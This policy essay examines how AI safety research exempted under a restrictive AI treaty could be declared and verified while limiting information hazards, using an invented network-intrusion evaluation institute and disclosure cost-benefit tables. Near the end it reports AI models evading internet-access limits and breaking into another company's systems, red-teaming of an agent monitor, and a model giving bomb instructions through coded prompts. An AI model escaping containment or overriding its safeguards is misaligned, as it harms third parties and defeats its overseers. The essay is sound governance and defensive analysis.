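# Keeping exempt AI safety research open to checking without spreading dangerous findings

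## Why safety research is exempted, and why openness about it can do harm

In an agreement that restricts AI development, whether a treaty or a looser bargain, governments promise not to build certain AI systems or do the research that would lead to them. Such an agreement would probably exempt research into making AI safe. Exempt research is safety, defensive or evaluation work that an agreement permits even though it prohibits or restricts similar work. An exemption makes cheating easier, because a government can call a forbidden project safety research. The obvious remedy is to let outsiders see the work, but safety researchers find out how AI systems can do harm, and a full account of their findings would help anyone who wants to do that harm. Disclosure rules have to deal with both problems, as does the inspectorate, the national or international body that checks whether the parties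 keep the agreement.

As of late November 2026, no AI agreement with such an exemption is in force. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold talks by November ("super intelligence" is the term President Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI). The two countries also agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes them as confidence-building measures, not arms control. The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions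 made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the promise is not in any written statement. The accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September is one page long and creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that the political will for it is missing.

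### Why an agreement would leave room for safety research

Scher and colleagues' draft would have a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model) and require approval for runs above 10²². These limits would become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and could then be trained without approval. The draft therefore restricts research on AI methods as well as the size of training runs, though Scher and colleagues grant that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

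Once the ban covers research, safety research needs explicit permission to continue, and the parties have strong reasons to grant it. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose lasts until the danger has passed. One condition they suggest for lifting it is that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) has a years-long record of solving its problems. An agreement that stopped this research could not meet its own conditions for ending.

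A ban on training would not remove the models that people already have. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained above the prohibited level as of mid-2025. Developers have released many of them for anyone to copy and run, so defenders will still need to know what such models can do. The inspectorate will need to know too. The draft limits computation only because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, so someone has to test finished models to see whether the limit is still set at the right level. For these reasons, the draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations.

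Exempting every safety technique would let through some of the progress an agreement was meant to stop, because some techniques make a model both safer and more capable. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) call these side effects "capability externalities". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. They accept that for some projects such side effects could be a reason not to do the research at all.

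### How the exemption could hide prohibited work

An exemption for safety research depends on the purpose of the work, which inspectors cannot observe. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, leaves out agreements that are solely about intentions because a state can verify only claims that have observable consequences. At an exempt laboratory, inspectors can observe the model, chips, staff and tests. A team that wants to know whether a model can break into computer networks needs a capable model, people who understand intrusions, realistic targets and persistence in drawing out the model's best performance. A team that wants to build an intrusion tool needs the same things, and the first team could later be ordered to build one.

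*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined this difficulty across 24 military technologies, rating each for distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and for integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. When the uses look alike, a violator can disguise military activity as civilian, so the other side has to inspect more closely. When the technology is widely used, closer inspection exposes much that is unrelated to the agreement. States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology with both problems, including cyber weapons and drones. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology is used in few areas, and states accepted intensive inspection of it.

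Vaynman and Volpe's evidence is qualitative, and they do not claim that technology alone settles the matter. Still, AI research seems to belong with the hard cases. Its products are files, civilian and military development are mostly the same, and a laboratory can switch from one to the other about as fast as it can change its instructions. The nuclear case suggests a partial solution, in which the parties keep exempt research separate from other work by confining it to declared institutes with their own hardware. Inspectors who look closely at those institutes will then see little besides exempt research.

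Openness helps expose falsely labelled research. If an institute publishes its aims, methods and results, other people can compare its stated purpose with its work. A rival government can ask why a project declared as defensive has produced no defences. Scientists can repeat the tests or notice that the experiments do not suit the question, and the public can find out what its government has been paying for. Openness also lets an honest institute show that it is honest. But it cannot reveal a project that nobody declared. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, because a state can fairly easily give a credible account of what a known team does but can hardly demonstrate that no other team exists.

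### What a true finding can do

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He lists many kinds of hazard, and three of them matter for exempt research.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes merely demonstrating that something is possible encourages others to try it. An attention hazard can arise even when the ideas and data are already published, because someone who wants to do harm has countless options, and pointing out a few especially potent ones shortens the search for the best. Safety research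 aims to focus on the worst weaknesses, and Bostrom concludes that the better defenders do this, the more useful their discussions become to an enemy.

His paper catalogues these harms, but he says he does not try to determine how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Calling a finding an information hazard is therefore not yet a reason to withhold it.

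### Two errors

A disclosure rule that reveals too little can let a weapons programme pass as safety research to outsiders, while one that reveals too much can spread a dangerous method. If the only choice is how much to publish, reducing either risk increases the other.

Inspectors who miss a programme this year may find it next year, though perhaps too late, whereas nobody can recall a method from the people who have read it. This is a reason to withhold findings when in doubt, but a weaker one than it seems, because concealment can also reveal information. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it. If an institute publishes everything for three years and then stops publishing on one project, its rivals can infer which project to look into.

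Arms-control scholars know a close relative of this conflict. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a deal needs enough monitoring to assure one state that the other complies, but not so much that the monitored state becomes insecure. In their model one state may arm in secret while another watches. A deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

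The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret investment in arms succeeds, W − V is the value of being newly armed minus the value of being caught and punished, k is the cost of the investment, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the cheater's expected loss. It equals S, the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, times the chance that the cheating is discovered. If the investment succeeds, everyone sees the new weapons. If it fails, the watching state still detects it with probability τ.

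As an invented example, if λ is 0.1 and the watching state detects 20% of secret efforts (τ = 0.2), the bracket comes to 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28. If it detects 80%, the bracket comes to 0.82, which nearly triples the expected penalty. An exemption for safety research lowers τ, because a cheating state can pass off secret work as safety research, and openness raises it again. But inspectors who raise τ may also learn things that would help their own side in a conflict. Past some point, the watching state does better by breaking the deal and using what it knows. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than that, no deal is possible.

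Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide, and other governments were never reassured. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only arms that each side could count from outside. The Iraqi case is the most relevant to exempt research because it shows that a state can refuse access for a reason other than guilt and still look guilty.

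Harack and colleagues say the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the exposed information is, how much the other side's intelligence services already know, and how specific the check is. A check that revealed nothing except compliance might involve no trade-off, but past checks seldom came close to that. The paper's example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacks a formal verification protocol partly because offensive and defensive work are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would have had to gather information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets.

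Coe and Vaynman describe how inspection can harm the host by giving the inspecting state an advantage. With AI safety research, a dangerous method that leaks from an inspectorate or appears in a journal may also reach criminals and governments outside the agreement, which would harm both host and inspector. Rivals who inspect each other's missile bases have no comparable shared interest in keeping the inspectors' notes private.

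### An invented institute

Suppose that an institute holds an exemption to run dangerous-capability evaluations, which are tests of whether an AI system can help cause serious harm. It gives a model 200 network-intrusion tasks, and the model completes 20 of them, or 10%. The staff then devise a new method of elicitation, the general name for techniques that draw the best performance out of a model during a test. With the new method the model completes 90 tasks, or 45%. The institute now knows four things that outsiders do not:

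- the score, including the rise from 10% to 45%;
- the elicitation method that produced the rise;
- the 200 tasks;
- the logs, which record what the model did at each attempt.

This is a real safety finding, because anyone who tested the same model in the old way has underestimated its ability to break into networks by a factor of four or more, and may have released it or left a network undefended as a result. But a suspicious neighbouring country could, just as accurately, describe the same work as a state-backed laboratory making an AI system more than four times as good at breaking into networks.

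Checking compliance and mounting an attack may require different information, which may offer a partial way out. An inspector wants to know which model the institute used, how much computing it consumed, whether anyone took the work beyond the declared project, and whether the new method retrained the model or only changed how staff prompted it. The last distinction matters under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which counts retraining as a training run. Hardware records and dated files would answer most of these questions and are of little use to an attacker, who wants the method. But some information serves both purposes. The logs that prove what the institute ran also record successful intrusions, and an inspector who doubts the 45% may have to see the tasks. Even the score alone carries an attention hazard, because anyone who sees it learns that more effort gets better results from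 the model. Which class each part of a finding belongs in therefore has to be decided case by case.

Several groups have a legitimate interest in the finding. The inspectorate must be able to decide whether the institute stayed within its exemption. The model's developer and the people who defend networks need enough detail to act on, and need it early. Other scientists need reason to believe the result. The public, which bears the risk either way, needs some assurance that work described as safety research really is safety research. The institute has to know in advance what it must hand over, or it will avoid the work.

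The other governments in the agreement are the hardest to satisfy. They will not simply take the inspectorate's word, especially if they suspect that a rival controls it, and they may run intrusion programmes of their own. The government with the strongest reason to demand proof that the institute is not building a weapon may also be the one best able to use the method as a weapon. Bucknall and colleagues raise the same worry about rivals working together on tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, because this cooperation can leak sensitive national-security information to the partner.

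## What an exempt project must declare

An institute files a declaration with the inspectorate before it starts a project. The declaration covers who will do the work and where, its purpose, the models and computing power it will use, the planned tests and who is paying. The project has no dangerous findings yet, so the declaration can be detailed at little risk. It gives inspectors an address to visit, people to interview and a computing figure to compare with hardware records. Inspectors need to know the funder because they should ask why, for example, a defence ministry is paying for an academic project. A declaration also commits the institute to an explanation before anyone asks for one. If inspectors find an intrusion tool at an undeclared project, the staff can claim whatever purpose fits it.

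Declarations carry a small risk. A list of planned tests is an attention hazard, and a thief could use a register of all exempt projects to find the buildings that hold capable models and people skilled at drawing out their worst behaviour. A declaration should therefore describe the kinds of test, while the tests themselves stay at the institute.

### Exemptions in the draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft has two versions, which differ on who may grant an exemption. One version, *Article IV*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting the race to superintelligence. It requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, the committee of governments that oversees the inspectorate, to exempt safety evaluations. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the inspectorate's technical staff grant exemptions, and any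 Council member can veto them. The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, so either could block the other's safety evaluations.

In both versions, the exemption only loosens the limits on training. An exempt project may go above 10²⁴ operations under supervision, and can expect approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Other developers who plan a run in that range must first report it, hand over the training code and an estimate of the computation, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. In the website's version, a run is approved if the inspectorate doesn't respond within 30 days, though it can extend that period any number of times. Scher and colleagues instead require written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector who are both at the training site.

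A separate article restricts research and names no exemption for safety work. The website's *Article VIII* divides restricted research into controlled research, which governments must monitor and open to review, and banned research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. The restrictions cover any method that would make frontier models more capable and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues restrict only work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification. In both versions, a division of the inspectorate classifies the research. Work on a safety technique that also makes models more capable could therefore continue only if officials classed it as controlled.

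The invented institute might not have to declare anything under these rules. If its new elicitation method only changes how staff prompt the model, the method falls outside Scher and colleagues' definition of the methods used to create frontier models, although their notes do count better algorithms for running finished models as progress to be stopped. If the method retrains the model, it may still use fewer than 10²² operations, and runs that small don't have to be reported. Scher and colleagues want the inspectorate to follow progress in elicitation in case a new prompting method makes an old model much better at something critical. Their remedy is to test models, but tests would show the inspectorate only what a model can do, not whether a project has found a way to make it do more.

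The institute's chips are easier to find. Scher and colleagues would have each government register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and governments would update it at least every 90 days.

*Article IX* on the book's website would require each government to set up a secure way to report and contain forbidden discoveries made by accident, and to pass the reports to the inspectorate. Governments must also penalise restricted research, and the article does not protect researchers who report their own discoveries from those penalties. Without that protection, a frightened researcher may delete the files and say nothing. The article would also let inspectors interview researchers and place permanent auditors in projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research, a description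 that fits an exempt institute fairly well.

### Plans, records and signatures

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, catalogues 28 mechanisms that inspectors could use to verify the treaty's research restrictions. Twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves to the inspectorate, and four of those consist mainly of paperwork.

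Registration means that an organisation submits its research plans before starting the work. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidents, because officials can warn researchers whose plans include forbidden work. It also removes the excuse that a violation was accidental. If an organisation registers everything, any forbidden work that turns up is either the officials' mistake or a deliberate evasion. But nobody can reliably predict where research will lead, so an honest plan can still result in forbidden work.

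Under pre-publication review, researchers submit their results before publishing them. This helps more against information hazards than against cheating, since a government building a weapon does not want to publish. Computer scientists, who often work in public code repositories, would have to stop doing so for high-risk topics.

Record-keeping requires an organisation to keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of computing work, and to produce them when inspectors ask. Scher thinks organisations would accept this more readily than a resident auditor, but that it would provide weaker evidence. An honest institute could also use its records to show what it was doing on a given day. Signed attestations are the cheapest of the four. At regular intervals, five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no restricted research is under way or planned. This follows American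 company law, which requires chief executives to certify financial reports and makes false statements a crime. Scher says attestations would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They may be useful mainly because several people then know the rule, have signed their names to it, and could later become whistleblowers.

Scher ranks the mechanisms informally by cost and benefit. Of the 12 for declared organisations, automated review of the organisation's code comes first and resident auditors second. Attestations come sixth, registration seventh, pre-publication review eighth and record-keeping tenth. The ranking is one author's untested judgement, but the order makes sense for exempt research, because paperwork records what an institute says it is doing and inspectors need another way to check whether that is true.

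Projects need to be declared even if hardware is. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of them with less computing capacity than 8 H100s. The smallest cluster the draft treaty would register is twice that size. Hardware records are more useful at a later stage, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers need bigger clusters to learn which.

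Scher also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect, so a declaration should list both the human staff and the AI systems that will write code or run experiments.

### How two weapons treaties treat defensive work

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an exemption much like the one an AI agreement would need. It bans chemical weapons but lets states make small amounts of the most dangerous agents, listed in Schedule 1, for research, medicine and protection against chemical attack. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, says no state may hold more than 1 tonne of these agents in total. A state must make them in a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, though it may also make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes at one other facility.

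A medical or research laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year does not have to declare anything. The convention expressly excludes protective work from this allowance, so a military laboratory has to declare even a few grams. Outside the main facility, only protective work has to report its production methods. The drafters evidently thought that defensive research needed closer watching than medicine because it looks so much like preparation for attack.

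A state must send inspectors the location and a detailed technical description of a new facility at least 180 days before work begins, and give the same notice of planned changes. Every year it declares what it expects to make in the next year, and afterwards what it made, used and kept. Inspectors visit the site and monitor it with instruments. At facilities other than the main one, they check that staff make no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, that nothing goes to another use, and that quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose".

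States file these declarations, though not all on time. The OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, reports that 66 states with activities to declare and six with none met the March 2026 deadline for reporting on 2025 (OPCW, 2026). A year earlier the figures were 69 and seven. These counts cover industrial chemicals as well as protective work. States must also file a separate yearly report on their programmes for protection against chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, which adds that Britain met all its declaration deadlines.

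Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention also exchange yearly declarations that cover biodefence programmes. But the exchange is one of the convention's confidence-building measures, which Scher and colleagues describe as non-binding, and no inspectorate checks the contents. Other governments therefore cannot tell whether a declaration is complete. The United States, for example, left some biodefence projects out of its declarations.

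Exempt AI research would need the chemical treaty's rules, but its material is more like that of biology. An inspector can weigh a nerve agent and compare the amount with what a mask test requires, but the invented institute has nothing comparable to weigh. Inspectors there could count chip-hours, copies of the model and attempts at each task, but these figures indicate danger much less directly than grams of a nerve agent do, partly because a clever prompt uses almost no computing power.

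### Which projects, and how early

An early treaty proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), would have states report the amount and location of large concentrations of hardware, but not research projects. That keeps the paperwork light, but inspectors would know where the chips are without knowing what anyone claims to be doing with them.

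If every exempt project needs a declaration, failing to declare one is a breach whatever its content, and inspectors do not have to argue about what the staff expected to find. If only risky projects need one, the institute has to judge the risk itself, because nobody else can do so before work starts. A team may honestly underestimate the risk of its project, which gives a dishonest team an excuse for not declaring.

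The objection to declaring every experiment is the number of declarations it would produce. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. If all those people declared every experiment, the inspectorate would be overwhelmed and would probably start approving declarations unread. The chemical treaty keeps its numbers down with the 100 g allowance. The obvious equivalent, a computing limit below which nobody declares anything, would let through the projects that most need watching, because a dangerous-capability evaluation can be small and still turn up something serious.

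Based on the chemical precedent, I think it would be better to require a declaration from every project that claims the exemption, but to vary the length. A project that studies why models give wrong medical advice might file five lines. One that tests whether a model can attack networks or help make a pathogen should file a full page, however few chips it uses. Research that needs no exemption would stay out of the register.

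Early notice is a greater burden in AI than in chemistry. A chemical facility stands for decades, so 180 days is a small part of its life. If the institute had to wait 180 days to test a newly released model, the public would use that model for half a year before anyone knew whether it could break into networks. In that time, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by about 40%, at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume. Where a rival's inspector must approve each run in writing, the rival can also deliberately hold up safety work by responding slowly.

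The convention suggests a solution, because its long notice applies to the facility and it requires no separate approval for each batch. An AI agreement could ask for six months' notice of a new institute, with its buildings, hardware, managers and funders, and only a few weeks' notice of each project there. Scher thinks officials could automate much of the review of plans and so work far faster than the boards that approve medical research. Approving plans automatically if officials don't reply within 30 days would keep an idle inspectorate from holding up the institute, but it would also let someone hide one plan by filing 300 in the same week. Dangerous-capability evaluations should therefore need an explicit answer, with a right of appeal if officials don't give one.

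### Where declarations fail

A declared purpose helps inspectors only if some activities would contradict it. "To improve cyber defence" describes the invented project accurately, but it also describes many others, including the first year of an intrusion programme. The chemical treaty links purpose to quantity, so a state that claims to be testing masks cannot explain several hundred kilograms of a toxic chemical. An AI institute can similarly declare who will use the result, for what decision, and how many attempts the measurement needs. Estimating a success rate takes a moderate number of attempts at many tasks, so thousands of attempts at three tasks suggest that the team is perfecting those three intrusions.

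Scher regards secret, undeclared data centres as the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to do most of the finding. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency also drew on intelligence from member states in the cases of Iran's undeclared enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, but no party has ever used this right. In Scher and colleagues' draft, such an inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The draft relies instead on each country's intelligence services to watch the other country.

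A register still helps indirectly with secret sites. An engineer who works on model intrusions in an unmarked building can check whether the project is registered, and will know to report it if it isn't.

Plans also go out of date when staff change their methods, a funder asks for something extra, or a side result becomes more interesting than the original question. The rules may change too. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the inspectorate move the boundary of restricted research immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting would create a security risk. The chemical treaty deals with this by requiring the same information before and after the year's work, so that inspectors can compare the two. Once a year is too slow for AI, but the 90-day updates that the draft requires for chips would suit projects too.

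### A declaration for the invented institute

Suppose the institute files the following page before it runs its 200 tasks. All the particulars are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Project | Measure how well one publicly released model can break into computer networks |
| People | Director, project lead and nine staff, with names and roles attached; one AI coding assistant, which logs all its work |
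| Site | Hall B at the institute's only campus, with no connection to outside networks |
| Hardware | 24 H100-equivalent chips, already on the national chip register |
| Purpose | Tell the developer and the national network-defence agency whether the model needs stronger safeguards |
| Model | One version, with a digital fingerprint to identify it |
| Tests | 200 tasks on simulated networks, in five classes, with about ten attempts at each |
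| Methods | Prompting and added software tools; no retraining |
| Computing | At most 2,000 chip-hours |
| Dates | Start 30 days after filing, if the inspectorate agrees; finish within 90 days |
| Funding | Science ministry 80%, private foundation 20%; no military or intelligence money or staff |
| Records | Log of every attempt and dated copies of all code, for inspectors to examine on site |
| Changes | New filing before the institute adds a model, site, funder or partner, retrains the model or exceeds the computing limit |
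| Signatures | Director and five staff from different teams, who confirm that the entries are complete |

Inspectors can check the entries against one another. Ten attempts at each of 200 tasks makes 2,000 attempts, and the limit allows one chip-hour for each, so the project would have to explain much heavier computing use. The limit also rules out large-scale training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week, or roughly 2,800 chip-hours, to reach 10²² operations. Even if the staff secretly used the whole allowance for retraining, they would stay below the level at which the draft requires a report. A small amount of retraining would still fit within the limit, so the page has to exclude it separately, and inspectors have to look at the code to confirm that none takes place.

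The page names five classes of task without describing any task. Even so, a rival intelligence service would have some interest in it, and under Scher and colleagues' draft the inspectorate would pass it to both the United States and China. The inspectorate's confidentiality rules determine what else it may do with the page.

When the staff find the method that takes the model from 10% to 45%, they do not have to file again if the method involves only prompting and tools. If a jump in the score required a new filing, anyone with access to the register could infer that the institute had found something, and roughly when. The duty to file again should therefore depend on what the staff do rather than on their results, and they should report the finding to the inspectorate by a more private route.

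## Which parts of a finding are dangerous to share

The invented institute's staff know how to raise a model's score on network-intrusion tasks from 10% to 45%, and they have to decide what to tell whom. The finding has six parts, which they can share or withhold separately: the fact that it exists, the score, the threat model, the elicitation method, the test items and the logs. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, suggests a first way to divide them. A company or country may want to tell others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, so that they can help reduce it, but methods of drawing more dangerous abilities out of the system could be too sensitive to share.

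### What each part gives a checker and an attacker

Someone who learns only that the finding exists knows that the institute tested this model and found a serious ability to break into networks. That lets a checker ask for the rest and compare it with the declaration, but it also tells an attacker where to look, which can be enough to do harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of messages that prompted weapons programmes without containing any technical detail. American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. When Western powers publicly renounced such weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they were useful and developed its own.

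The score consists of two numbers, 45% and 10%. Network defenders can learn from the 45% what the model can do, and checkers can compare it with the developer's safety claims. Publishing the 10% adds to the attention hazard by revealing that a better method exists, but checkers need it to judge earlier tests of the same model.

A threat model describes who could misuse an ability, how, and how much damage they could do. It helps a checker judge whether the 200 tasks resemble real attacks, but it also gives an attacker a plan with the unpromising options already removed. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights from risk models widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. They thought a risk model's structure was often more useful to others than its numbers, which can be more sensitive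 and harder to apply elsewhere.

The elicitation method is the most useful part to an attacker, who can try it on the same model the same day. Bucknall and colleagues give a harmless example of how such methods spread: telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their reasoning models. A checker needs the method to find out what the old 10% result measured and whether the staff retrained the model, which their declaration ruled out. A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because its developer has instructed it to refuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends giving evaluators more information partly so that they can tell which. If the new method only gets round refusals, the developer may be able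 to fix the problem quickly.

A checker can use the test items to see whether the tasks were realistic or too easy. The items help attackers less than the method does, because a task states a goal without explaining how to achieve it. Still, Bucknall and colleagues warn that a quantitative test lets anyone trying to build a dangerous ability measure their progress. Publishing the items also ruins the test, since a developer can train a model on them. Song and colleagues want evaluators to keep their materials secure for that reason.

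The logs are the best evidence that the institute ran what it says it ran and did not discard failures, but they also contain worked examples of 90 successful intrusions. The institute can give a checker the times, computing use and model fingerprint without the transcripts, at little risk. It can also limit what the logs contain. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises biologists to take as few steps as possible towards an actual hazard, because a practical demonstration can add to the danger. The institute used simulated networks, so its logs record no way into a real one.

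### The decision rule

A part of a finding should go to a given audience if

D + C > (p₁ − p₀) × H

where p₁ is the probability of misuse if the institute releases the part, p₀ is the probability if it does not, and H is the size of the harm. D is the gain to defenders and C the gain to checkers. Only the rise in probability counts, so releasing something attackers already have costs almost nothing, however alarming it looks.

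Most of the considerations behind p₁ − p₀ and D come from Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They ask whether attackers would have found the knowledge themselves and whether they could use it. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how hard it would be to spread. They don't accept that another team will soon publish the same thing as a reason to publish, and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

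Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the other benefits of openness, including better monitoring of research. An agreement with an exemption depends on monitoring, so the rule needs C as well.

Suppose misuse of the institute's method would cause $200 million of damage, and having the method would make each of three kinds of attacker 10 percentage points more likely to cause that damage within a year. These figures are invented.

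- State teams have a 90% chance of devising the method themselves, so release adds 1 point.
- Criminal groups have a 20% chance of devising it, so release adds 8 points.
- Amateurs would never devise it, but only one in 20 could apply a written description, so release adds 0.5 points.

Publication therefore raises the probability of misuse by about 9.5 percentage points, which makes the expected harm $19 million. If the institute published ready-to-run software, half the amateurs could use it, so the increase would be 14 points and the expected harm $28 million.

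Telling only the model's developer, the national network-defence agency and the inspectorate carries much less expected harm. If there is a 5% chance that the method leaks from them, the expected harm is just under $1 million. If the developer can then strengthen its safeguards and cut the probability of misuse by 5 percentage points, the gain is $10 million, so the institute should tell them.

The case for publication then depends on what it adds to confidential disclosure. The gains in the table are assumptions too. D covers other developers and network operators, and C covers scientists, other governments and the public.

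| Part | Rise in probability of misuse | Expected harm | D | C | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0.2 points | $0.4m | $1m | $1m | Yes |
| Score | 0.5 points | $1m | $2m | $2m | Yes |
| Full threat model | 3 points | $6m | $2m | $0.5m | No |
| Method, in writing | 9.5 points | $19m | $5m | $1m | No |
| All 200 tasks | 1 point | $2m | $0.5m | $1m | No |
| Full logs | 6 points | $12m | $1m | $2m | No |

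The combined gain from publishing the score is $4 million, so the institute should publish it unless doing so would add more than 2 points, which is $4 million of expected harm. Whether to publish the method depends on how likely criminals are to devise it themselves. If that chance were 90%, publication would add only 2.5 points, or $5 million of harm, and the institute should publish. Evidence about what criminals already know is therefore more useful here than another study of the method. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard usually calls for caution, because underestimating the hazard is worse than overestimating it, and that information which reduces the uncertainty is very valuable.

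The harm from attackers and the gain to defenders both increase with H, but the gain to checkers may not. When a pandemic is possible, the gain to checkers is therefore small compared with the other two terms, so it can seldom justify publishing something that helps attackers more than defenders. Checkers would have to see such material in confidence.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

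In computer security, people have long argued that publishing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the software's maker has had time to fix it. The AI field took up the argument in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics used ideas from the same field. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to help others prepare defences against such text. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that holding the model back was futile.

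Shevlane and Dafoe replied that software flaws are an unusually favourable case for publication. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it. By contrast, when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locking system. A published centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but does not help others protect themselves from one. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can remove people's trust in a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that, considering security alone, publication would do more harm than good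 in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. They based this on the properties of the field and did not count the attacks that publication had caused or prevented.

The invented finding falls between their cases. Network operators can patch their systems, and the developer can tighten its safeguards. But patching one flaw does not stop a method that makes the model better at finding others. If the developer has released the model for download, the developer also cannot recall the copies.

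More recent evidence supports letting outsiders examine AI systems, but it doesn't show that they need to publish everything they see. In March 2026, an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first assessment of its kind. The paper contrasts it with OpenAI's internal testing, where models got round limits on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, before outsiders had meaningfully scrutinised those controls. METR's tester worked with privileged access, so defenders benefited from the findings without first making the weaknesses public.

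Outsiders without such access also find problems that developers miss. Song and colleagues cite a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who wrote in an unusual code. Researchers discovered this only after the model's release. In the decision rule, this counts as a reason to publish enough about a risk for others to look for similar ones.

### Biosecurity's objections to secrecy

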